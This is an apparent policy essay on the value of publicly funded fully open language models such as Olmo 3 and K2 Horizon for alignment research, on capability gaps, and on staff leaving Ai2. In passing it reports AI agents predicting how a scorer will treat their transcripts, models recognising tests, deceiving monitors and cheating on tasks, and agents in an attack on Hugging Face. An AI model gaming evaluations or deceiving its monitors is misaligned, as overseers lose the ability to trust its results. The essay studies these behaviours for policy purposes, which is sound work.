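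The dispute is hard to settle because Qwen's training data isn't public. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treated a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards, which assumes part of the paper's conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* checked its data against a list of the sources Alibaba had named. With Olmo 3, both groups could have searched the training text itself.

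Shao and colleagues recommend testing such methods on several families of models instead of only the customary one. Their own comparison didn't strictly need a fully open model, because comparing Qwen with Llama also showed that Qwen was unusual. Adding OLMo 2 as a third family made the finding more secure.

### What the studies needed and who paid

Two of these teams trained models from scratch. They needed computing time, a public corpus and working code, and would have gained little from a more capable Olmo.

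| Study | Release it relied on most | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | Dolci, and Olmo 3's checkpoints from before preference training | Goodfire |
| *The Model Organism Lottery* | OLMo's post-training data and an early enough checkpoint | Not compared here |
| O'Brien and colleagues | DCLM and the design of Pythia | EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford |
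| Tice and colleagues | The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, DCLM and Dolci | Geodesic Research, the universities of Cambridge and Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and an independent researcher |
| Shao and colleagues | The weights of Qwen, Llama and OLMo 2 | A group of 14 that included Lambert, then at Ai2 |

The British government employs the AI Security Institute's researchers, so public money supported the two pretraining studies at least through salaries. The affiliations don't show who paid for the computing. Goodfire is a company, and its study shows that private firms can benefit from open releases as much as universities do. Stability AI provided the computing for the Pythia models, Ai2 finished OLMo 2 before the NSF award began, and the public share of Olmo 3's cost is unclear.

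Tice and colleagues estimate that each training run took about 20,000 GPU hours, or $40,000 at $2 per GPU hour. Their three new models would therefore have cost about $120,000, and reusing the *Deep Ignorance* model saved them most of a fourth run. Supporters of research infrastructure hope for this kind of saving. In this case, however, O'Brien worked on both studies and knew the model well.

These prices support the case for funding computing instead, since at $2 an hour, OMAI's average annual value of $30.4 million would pay for 760 such runs. But Tice and colleagues also used Olmo 3's post-training data, and writing 2.15 million example conversations and some 270,000 preference pairs themselves would have been a large project. With a budget only for processors, they would have had no realistic way to turn their base models into assistants.

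### How common this research is

These studies show that fully open releases make some alignment research possible, but not how much of the field depends on them. Download figures don't measure this either, since they include downloads by people with no interest in alignment. Ai2's list of studies that used its models includes only successes, with no total for comparison. Some of the best-known work, including the studies of refusal and emergent misalignment, used open-weight or closed models.

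Even a careful count of the models named in papers could mislead. OLMo would count equally for the Spurious Rewards study, where it was one of several comparisons, and for the Goodfire study, which depended on Ai2's data. The count might also include Goodfire's main forecasting result under Llama, the model the team ran, and omit *Deep Ignorance*, which took its design from Pythia but trained new weights.

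To get a better count, researchers could take a random sample of alignment papers and check whether each study could have been done with weights alone. If 20 papers out of 400 needed a developer's data, code or intermediate checkpoints, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 7%. A few research assistants could do this in weeks, at a tiny fraction of the cost of another model. They should also record which of these materials each study needed, because a funder would spend differently if most researchers wanted preference data than if they wanted trillions of tokens of web text.

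## Whether findings on small open models hold for frontier models

A result that holds only for models like Olmo 3 is of little use to someone worried about GPT-6 Astra, however well researchers have traced its cause. The case for public funding requires at least some results to hold for frontier models too. Whether a result holds for both depends partly on how much the models differ and partly on what kind of result it is.

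### How far apart the models are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines scores on programming, office work, general knowledge and science into an Intelligence Index. The index covers many closed and open-weight models but has no current score for Olmo 3 or Apertus. Those two share first place on the company's separate Openness Index with 89 out of 100, losing points only for their data licences.

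The newer K2 Horizon models, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in September 2026, give a better idea of where fully open models stand. The six models have between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters. The university describes all of them as fully open and claims a record for size (MBZUAI, 2026). The largest scores 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*.

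The table compares it with other models. The scores on version 5.0 come from a comparison that Google DeepMind published to promote Gemini 4.

| Model | What the developer released | Score | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Access only | 59 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Access only | 57 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Access only | 53 | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Weights | 42 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weights | 36 | 4.3 |
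| K2 Horizon 375B | Weights, data and code | 31 | Uncertain |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Weights and much of the data | 14 | 5.0.1 |

Scores from different versions can't be compared directly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3, but on version 5.0 Astra rose to 57 and Fable fell to 49. The order is still fairly clear, with closed models first, then open-weight models, then fully open ones. GLM-5.3 Flash, the third-best open-weight model on version 4.3, trails the closed leaders by 11 points, so the best open-weight model trails them by no more than that. K2 Horizon trails them by 22 points if its score belongs to version 4.3, and by 28 if it belongs to version 5.0. Olmo 3 has less than a tenth as many parameters as K2 Horizon and would probably do worse. None of the American or European programmes built K2 Horizon, so a researcher who wants a stronger fully open model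 than Olmo 3 may now have to use one from Abu Dhabi.

People often quote a much smaller gap. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

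Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is an example of such a lag. Released in April 2026, it scored 151.6, less than the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier. These scores are imprecise. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

The four-month figure and the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber ability both describe open-weight models from well-funded companies, not Olmo 3, Apertus or Prelude.

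The estimated lag may also be too low for open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber ability and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and argues that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap because testers sometimes run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. Interconnects objects that Epoch and the US government's testers both use a simple standard setup, whereas companies train their models to work inside software such as Claude Code. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how the models perform as agents.

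Computing power explains only part of the gap. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, slightly fewer than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that the rule of thumb gives for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, while Apertus struggled to match Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Moonshot's better result presumably came from its architecture, data and post-training. Training GPT-5 may have taken 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 60 times as many as Olmo 3, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative.

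Nathan Lambert thinks fully open developers are losing ground in post-training. In Interconnects, he bases this on how quickly other laboratories were improving with newer methods, including training for long agentic tasks and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them.

Lambert gives no measurement, but he saw the problem from inside Ai2, which had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 and finished it in November. He thinks the team reacted too slowly to reasoning models. He wrote before K2 Horizon came out, so the situation may have improved a little. If he is right, the gap is growing in the part of training that alignment researchers have studied most successfully with Ai2's releases.

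### What has carried over so far

Findings on a weaker model can hold for a stronger one if the same process produces the behaviour in both. The best evidence for this comes from experiments repeated on models of different sizes or from different developers.

Arditi and colleagues found the direction behind refusal in all 13 chat models they studied. Emergent misalignment appeared both in GPT-4o and in a model with half a billion parameters. But GPT-4o is no longer close to the frontier. Epoch AI gives its November 2024 version a score of 129.4, 30 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, and that difference is nearly four times the gap between open-weight and closed models. Emergent misalignment has held over a wide range of model sizes, but newer models have had very different post-training, which could suppress the effect or make it worse.

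Who developed a model can matter as much as its size. Repeating the random-rewards experiment on five sizes of Qwen might have made the result look reliable without revealing that it depended on tendencies particular to Qwen. A result that appears in Qwen, Llama and Olmo is more likely to hold for a closed model than one that appears only in many versions of Qwen.

Repairs also need to be tested on more than one model. When Bhalla and colleagues tried theirs on several Olmo and Llama models, only reward shaping worked fairly consistently. Someone who got a good result from another repair on a single model could easily have recommended it to companies too soon.

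Methods can also be useful where the original findings don't apply. The preference pairs that weakened Olmo's refusals are specific to Ai2's data. OpenAI's preference data may contain nothing like them, but OpenAI could still use the same method to search it. The method would have to work on a larger model and a different dataset, but the larger model wouldn't have to share any of Olmo's faults. Tools for tracing and measuring behaviour are therefore a better reason to fund open models than a catalogue of the models' own mistakes.

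### What may need a more capable model

Some behaviours require abilities that small models lack. For example, OpenAI's agents worked together on the July attack on Hugging Face, and many of their transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Olmo 3 can handle about 65,000 tokens at once, and K2 Horizon only 524,000. Software can summarise earlier work so that an agent can continue beyond its limit, but the model must also be good enough at the task to make progress.

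Open-weight models are much closer to the frontier on agent tasks than fully open models are. Artificial Analysis tests agents on 657 business tasks in simulated software and gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks one of its rules. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 62.2%, compared with 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A researcher studying how agents break rules could therefore use an open-weight model that does this kind of work nearly as well as the best closed one. She would not have the training data, but that is a reasonable trade-off if Olmo 3 completes too few of the tasks for its failures to be informative.

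It is also hard to tell bad intentions from confusion in weak models. In the experiment on what models read about AI, the baseline scored near chance, which could have reflected either. A more capable model would usually understand the choice, so such a score would be easier to interpret.

Recognising a test is a more complicated case because small models can already do a simple version of it, as the Llama model trained on Ai2's preference data did. OpenAI's agents went further and predicted how the scorer would treat their transcripts. Removing a few familiar question formats from the training data might stop the Llama model from recognising tests, but it would probably have little effect on an agent that can work out from its surroundings that it is being tested.

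Safeguards that work on small models may also work less well on larger ones. O'Brien and colleagues protected fairly small models by filtering dangerous biology out of their training data. A far more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary papers on related subjects.

Experiments on small models give better evidence that a behavior can occur than that it can't. If a 7-billion-parameter model learns to deceive its monitors after a particular kind of training, developers of larger models have reason to check for the same problem. If the model never attempts this, that may only be because it lacks the ability.

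### Olmicro and the limits of a trend line

Researchers can learn more from small models by studying how a behaviour changes with size. In November 2026, Ai2 announced Olmicro for this purpose, a set of five models ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They share a hybrid architecture and one training recipe. Ai2 released checkpoints from throughout training along with code, logs, test results and some shorter experiments with the architecture.

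Ai2 presents Olmicro as an update to Pythia, which dates from 2023 and lacks many later changes in how developers build language models. Olmicro's five models share a recipe, so a difference between them is more likely to come from size than a difference between Olmo and Llama would be. A researcher can also start from the same point in each model's training, change the data and see whether the effect grows or shrinks as the models get larger. Pythia still covers a much wider range of sizes, since its largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as its smallest, compared with only ten times for Olmicro.

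Suppose a researcher measures how much a change in the data reduces refusals in each of the five models. She could fit a straight line:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(parameters)

Here b is the change in the effect each time the number of parameters grows tenfold. She could then extend the line to predict the effect in a larger model. If the measurements scatter randomly around a line that really is straight, the margin of error for a prediction is:

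margin = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

In this formula, s is the typical scatter of the measurements around the line, n is the number of models, and x is the logarithm of the model size she wants a prediction for. The xᵢ are the logarithms of the sizes she measured, and x̄ is their average. For five models and a 95% margin, t is about 3.2. The last term under the square root widens the margin as the size she is predicting for gets further from the sizes she measured.

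The table assumes a scatter of 2 percentage points and five models spaced evenly on the logarithmic scale. The two largest sizes are those of K2 Horizon and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

| Size of the model to predict | Compared with Olmicro's largest | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 times | ±10 |
| 32 billion | 12 times | ±14 |
| 375 billion | 139 times | ±22 |
| 2.4 trillion | 889 times | ±29 |

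A forecast of a 40-point drop in refusals at 2.4 trillion parameters would therefore be compatible with a drop of anywhere from 11 to 69 points. The researcher could narrow this range by measuring each model more accurately, but the table already assumes, generously, that the line stays straight up to almost a thousand times the size of her largest model. A behaviour that needs a certain level of ability might be absent from all five models and common in a larger one. The fitted line would then be flat at zero with a tiny margin of error, and would wrongly predict that the larger model lacks the behaviour too.

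Frontier models differ from Olmicro in more than size. Qwen 3.8 uses only about 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token, so plotting a trend against model size involves some guesswork about which number to use. Companies also add long post-training and rarely say what it contains. A trend in Olmicro describes what would happen if Ai2 built a larger Olmicro, whereas alignment researchers want to know what happens in frontier models.

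Trends from small models can still be reliable for some purposes. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reproduces a summary of the Olmo Hybrid research, in which hybrid models learned more from each token than ordinary transformers, both in controlled comparisons across sizes and in the main training run. But pretraining efficiency tends to change smoothly with size, and the main run was only a modest step up. Researchers trying to predict deception in a frontier model may have neither advantage.

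### How a company could test the predictions

In a more convincing test, researchers would register predictions based on open models before a company checked them on its own frontier model. The forecasting method of Bhalla and colleagues would suit this test well because it predicts the effects of preference training before the training happens.

The researchers would first try the method on several open models and fix every setting. The company would then run it on its next set of preference data and give the forecasts to an outsider with structured access. After that, it would train the model, measure the listed behaviours and let the outsider compare the results with the forecasts. Registering the forecasts before training matters because a model's behaviour changes in hundreds of ways during training, and anyone can later find a few changes that fit a theory.

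Suppose the researchers forecast whether each of 20 behaviours will become more or less common, and get 16 right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well only about 0.6% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence if the behaviours tend to change together, as refusals of two kinds of dangerous request might. The researchers should also beat a simple rule, such as guessing that each behaviour will change in the same direction as it did in the company's last model.

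The most important comparison would be with a forecast from one of the company's own small models. If that forecast did just as well, the company could have learned the same thing without Olmo, although outsiders would still need an open model to develop and check the method. If the forecast based on open models did better, or revealed a problem that the company's staff had missed, that would be strong evidence in favour of the programmes that paid for those models.

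The choice of behaviours to forecast would matter too. Refusals are easy to measure, and the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis introduced in December 2026 could provide an independent benchmark. It measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones, and tests whether they still refuse when users try common tricks. But forecasting refusals accurately wouldn't show that the method can forecast whether an agent will cheat on a long task, so some of the 20 forecasts should be about agents.

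Frontier developers have the skills to test whether findings on open models hold for their own. According to Ai2, Google recreated the training run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with its own software and processors. This shows that a frontier developer can run an open recipe, although it did not test whether findings about Olmo apply to Gemini. Goodfire could also register predictions as part of its work monitoring OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI would not have to publish any training data, since readers would need only the predictions, the results and an outsider's confirmation that the predictions came first.

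## Whether public money is needed, and whether it lasts

If a company tested such predictions and they held, that would support public funding only if nobody else would have released an equally useful model. Pythia weakens that case, because a company supplied its computing time and the model has had many successors. A university in Abu Dhabi, the chip-maker NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a group at Stanford all release models described as fully open, though how much they publish varies widely.

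### What the other suppliers publish

K2 Horizon comes from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report, lists 380 checkpoints across the six models, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and the code for each stage. Four of the models were trained on the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and two pairs received identical batches of text. Researchers can therefore compare models that differ in little besides size or design, as they can with Pythia.

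It was also a bigger project than Olmo 3. Pretraining all six models took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly eight times as many as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. This estimate uses the same rule of thumb as before, counting only the parameters in use for each token. At Ai2's speed and $2 per GPU hour, the pretraining would cost about $17 million, not including trial runs.

IFM launched the models on 3 September 2026 but did not release everything at once. When Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, tried the datasets linked from the model pages the next day, the server refused access. At the time, IFM's page for a compressed version of the largest model, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, said that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". IFM had released most of this material by November.

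The remaining gap is in the post-training data. According to *K2-Horizon*, outsiders can regenerate this data with IFM's published software. But when a language model writes training examples, a second run generally produces different ones. A researcher could use the software to train a similar model, though she couldn't search the exact examples that taught K2 Horizon to refuse a request. Goodfire's work on Olmo depended on having the equivalent examples for that model. Olmo 3 is therefore still better for tracing a behaviour back to post-training, even though K2 Horizon is far more capable.

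NVIDIA's Nemotron models vary in openness. The AI bench's *Nemotron-3 Ultra* (2026) calls Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model from June 2026, "fully open", while the K2 Horizon team counts it among the open-weight models. Artificial Analysis (2025) scored the smaller Nemotron Nano 9B v2 at 67 out of 100 for openness, compared with 89 for Olmo 3, and credited NVIDIA with publishing detailed reports, software and datasets for both pretraining and post-training. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0* puts the model's licence one step below Olmo 3's, in a class that may carry some restrictions. The older Llama Nemotron line started from a finished Meta model, so NVIDIA had no pretraining data of its own to publish for it.

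Hugging Face's SmolLM3 is more open but much smaller, at 3 billion parameters. It is fifth in the European Open Source AI Index, whose August 2026 list appears to run from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university's AI school, is first, Apertus is second, Olmo is fourth and Llama Nemotron is 38th. Stanford's Marin isn't on the list. Ettinger and colleagues count it as fully open, but they are fellow developers rather than outside assessors.

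Researchers who need pretraining text and checkpoints could manage without the American and European programmes, at least for now. Those who need the original post-training data, with checkpoints from before and after each step, have fewer options. Among the larger models, they would probably choose Olmo 3 or Apertus, both of which have had public support.

### Why the others pay

K2 Horizon looks like another case of state funding. MBZUAI presented it as the work of "national institutions" and as a sign of the UAE's leadership in AI. The university also trains 80,000 federal employees under an agreement with a government agency. The National's *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (2026) connects the release to the country's attempt to rely less on oil and gas, and Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* called one of its predecessors a milestone for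 "technological sovereignty". MBZUAI announced no budget, so the state's share is unknown, but the market does not seem to have supplied this public good without help.

K2 Horizon weakens the argument for any one government to spend money on open models. American and Swiss researchers can download it for free, regardless of who paid for it. If Abu Dhabi is going to fund large open models anyway, the US government gets less additional research for its money.

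That depends on Abu Dhabi continuing its support. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters he wanted to set a reference point for open releases and show policymakers that openness and competitive performance can go together. One impressive release is enough to achieve both aims. A country that wants prestige from its models also has more reason to launch a new one than to answer questions about the data used for the previous one.

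NVIDIA's motive is more commercial and possibly more durable. NVIDIA sells processors, so it gains when more organisations train models, and published data and recipes make training easier. Companies that sell access to their models, by contrast, lose customers when others learn to build their own. NVIDIA has also invested in the open-weight developers Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*.

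The same motive explains NVIDIA's contribution to OMAI. Ai2 trains on NVIDIA's machines with NVIDIA's software, and the code that university groups then reuse is likely to work best on the same equipment. Students who learn on that equipment may ask for it in their next jobs. The NSF pays much of the cost of putting the machines to use. This is a good bargain for NVIDIA, whose donation has a stated value of $15.4 million a year. The donation is no less useful to Ai2 as a result, but NVIDIA might well have supported some open research without the NSF.

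Companies sometimes become less open. Mint reports that much of the American open-model sector grew up around Meta's Llama models, and Meta now generally keeps its most advanced technology closed. NVIDIA could do the same if, say, publishing training data began to hurt the developers it partly owns. People who had already downloaded Nemotron could keep using it, but in a few years they would be studying an outdated model.

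Investors have been reluctant to fund open models. Arcee AI, the small company building a model with the Department of Energy, trained an open-weight model called Trinity Large. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ εναντίον Κίνας* (2026), a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that nearly all the leading venture funds turned Arcee down. They doubted that a company could make money by giving its models away, and some feared that open models would hurt their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. A fully open developer would find it even harder to persuade them, because it also gives away its data.

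### The departures from Ai2

Public money isn't much use if the team it funds breaks up. Ai2 was the best-known fully open developer in the United States when OMAI began in August 2025, and within a year it had lost most of the people who led its work on language models.

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 told its staff of roughly 200 that Ali Farhadi, chief executive since July 2023, was leaving. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the departure for about six months, so the talks began only weeks after the NSF and NVIDIA announced the award. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money. He added that Ai2 had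 full funding for everything it planned in 2026 and that OMAI would continue as before.

Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi and three colleagues, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led both Olmo and OMAI, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led the Molmo models. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that a change at Ai2's main funder had contributed to the departures. The Fund for Science and Technology (FFST), a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Paul Allen's instructions, had been giving Ai2 an overall annual budget. It would now judge individual proposals instead, and these people expected it to favour practical applications over building open models.

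FFST neither confirmed nor denied the change, replying that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that it was still developing its wider strategy. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2 who took over as interim chief executive, said OMAI had a broad, experienced team able to carry it forward.

By mid-May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 employees at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Ai2 called this a "small number of departures". Ten people are about 5% of the staff, but a model like Olmo 3 depends on a few people who know why each part of the training recipe is there. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, was still at Ai2, and the board was still looking for a permanent chief executive.

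Nathan Lambert left Ai2 in July. In Interconnects, he writes that he never got another big post-training project started after Olmo 3 because changes were clearly coming. He thinks Ai2's culture will survive the "rebuild" and that it has plenty of resources for good research. In his view, the wider problem is that scientists can't easily get support for ambitious work in the public interest. He admits that he came very close to joining a company himself.

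Farhadi left seven months after the award, so $152 million was not enough to keep the team together, though it may have kept others from leaving. Microsoft's appeal was the scale of research it could offer, and presumably its salaries, neither of which OMAI could match.

### What Ai2 has released since, and the outlook for 2027

Ai2 has kept publishing since the departures, releasing Olmicro and the training software Olmo-core 3. On 30 November it announced a week of releases covering model training, research agents and multimodal AI. The next day it released a fully open agent with 4 billion parameters that searches for information and writes up what it finds. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, the agent was trained entirely in simulated search environments, and researchers get the software that generates them. The software could be valuable for alignment research, since a group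 could plant a misleading source in the simulation, retrain the agent and see whether it learns to trust the source.

But Ai2's news page listed no successor to Olmo 3 from August to November. Ai2 last updated its flagship in December 2025, before Farhadi left. Much of the new work applies AI to science. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to develop a climate model. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertises a post on CellOLMo, which would combine an open model such as Olmo with data on brain cells.

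FFST also still funds other kinds of open AI models. According to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*, it supports a programme that will build open models and datasets for biological design. This fits the reported preference for applications, but it is weak evidence of what FFST will do for Olmo.

Ai2's funding for 2027 is therefore only partly known. Hilf's assurance of full funding covered 2026. OMAI runs until July 2030, which makes it Ai2's firmest large funding commitment for open models, though most of the NSF's share is still planned. If FFST does turn away from open language models, Ai2 will have to pay for the next Olmo mainly from OMAI, new donors or successful proposals to FFST.

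This changes the argument about additionality. Olmo 3 owed a lot to Allen's philanthropy, so the NSF could claim little credit for it. If the philanthropy goes elsewhere, the next Olmo may exist only because of the public award. A less flattering possibility is that the award made it easier for the philanthropists to leave. The amount a grant really adds is:

new money = grant + what others give because of it − what others withdraw because of it

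The NSF grant averages $15 million a year, and NVIDIA's contribution averages $15.4 million. If NVIDIA gave only because the NSF did, and FFST withdrew nothing, the grant added $30.4 million a year. If NVIDIA would have given the same amount anyway, and FFST withdrew $10 million a year because of the NSF grant, the grant added only $5 million. Nothing public suggests that FFST acted because of the NSF. A funder could reduce the risk of donors withdrawing by asking them to commit to a minimum contribution before it signs.

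### OMAI next to what companies spend

The table shows how many years of OMAI's funding, at an average of $30.4 million a year, would equal each of the other sums. The $2 billion figure is for a hypothetical company and is the least that spending "billions" a year on computing could mean. The figures for Arcee and for investment in the three companies come from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

| Sum | Amount | Years of OMAI's average funding |
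|---|---|---|
| Computing for the whole Olmo 3 family | $16.7 million | 0.5 |
| Budget for Arcee's Trinity Large | About $20 million | 0.7 |
| All the capital Arcee has raised | $50 million | 1.6 |
| A company spending $2 billion a year | $2 billion | 66 |
| Money OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised in the first quarter of 2026 | Nearly $170 billion | About 5,600 |

A company that spends $2 billion a year spends as much in five and a half days as OMAI receives in a year. No plausible increase in the NSF's budget would close that gap, so a government that promises a publicly owned frontier model with funding on OMAI's scale is mistaken. Hilf's doubts about trying to keep pace with these companies seem justified.

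The comparison is much less informative about research. Companies use much of their computing to serve customers, and the money they raise has to last longer than a quarter. Many alignment experiments on open models are also cheap, such as the $1,300 repeat of Olmo 3's final preference-training run.

Arcee is a fairer comparison for a public programme. With about 30 employees, it pretrained Trinity Large in 33 days on 2,048 B300 processors, the type that Ai2 now has. The whole budget was about two-thirds of what OMAI gets in an average year. A small team can still train a respectable large model with this kind of money, provided that the team stays. The gap in spending makes it harder to keep the team, because hiring ten people from a non-profit is a minor expense for a company with billions.

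### What a funder can change

Governments can't control Microsoft's hiring, but they can design grants that suffer less from it.

Grant length is the easiest thing to adjust. BigScience lasted a year and left nobody to train another BLOOM, while OpenEuroLLM has three years and OMAI five. A long grant gives people a reason to stay, but it can also tie a funder to a plan that no longer makes sense. The NSF couldn't have foreseen in August 2025 that the core of the Olmo team would leave. A rolling grant would avoid some of this problem. Each year the funder would decide whether to pay for the year after next, so the team would always have at least a year's notice before losing its funding.

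Salaries are a harder problem. Ai2 offers $159,650 for the postdoctoral post on CellOLMo, and the NSF's average of $15 million a year would cover about 94 such salaries if it paid for nothing else. Trying to outbid Microsoft for senior researchers would quickly use up the budget. It may be wiser to expect departures and have two people learn each important job. Ten extra people at the postdoctoral salary would cost $1.6 million a year, about a tenth of the NSF's contribution, before benefits and overheads, and senior people would cost more.

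Full openness also gives some protection against losing staff. When the Olmo team left, its data, code and logs remained available to Ai2 and everyone else, and Google has already recreated the training run of the smaller Olmo 3. A closed laboratory that lost the same people to a rival would have had only its internal records and its remaining staff. But records don't replace the judgement of the people who left.

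Looking after old models is cheap, and grants rarely have a reason to cover it once a newer model is out. K2 Horizon shows roughly what it would take. If every checkpoint is as large as the finished model, the 380 checkpoints fill about 64 terabytes, and the published data bring the total to about 85. Storage at $25 per terabyte a month, an assumed price, would then come to:

85 terabytes × $25 × 12 months ≈ $25,500 a year

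Someone also has to fix broken links, keep the software working and answer questions about the data. Hiring one person to do this at the CellOLMo salary brings the total to about $185,000 a year, or 1.2% of the NSF's average annual contribution to OMAI. Ten years would cost less than $2 million, which a funder could set aside at the start. Some models could be useful enough to justify that expense for years, as deposited biological materials have been.

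The choice between one team and several is a real trade-off. Suppose that a developer has a 20% chance each year of giving up fully open models. The chance that it is still releasing them after five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With three such developers, the chance that at least one is still going is:

1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 70%

This assumes that the laboratories fail independently. Three American laboratories would not, because they recruit from the same pool and use NVIDIA's donated machines. Teams in Seattle, Lugano and Abu Dhabi come closer to independence, since they answer to different governments. Splitting a budget also makes each model smaller. If the NSF's $15 million a year were split three ways, each laboratory would get $5 million a year and would need more than three years of that to pay for Olmo 3's computing alone. OpenEuroLLM is already short of computing.

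Teams with different jobs would lose less from being split up. One team could train a large model every couple of years, and a smaller team could maintain the old releases and build sets of small models, such as Olmicro, for controlled experiments. The smaller team wouldn't need to work near the frontier, so it would have less to fear from a company with more processors, and its staff might be people who prefer that kind of work.

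Funders should also check that the models they pay for are fully open, since the developers of K2 Horizon and Prelude both used that label before publishing all the data. A funder could hold back the last instalment of a grant until an outside group has downloaded everything and successfully repeated one short stage of training. A preference-training run would be a good test, and at Olmo 3's prices it would cost less than flying two or three people to a project meeting.
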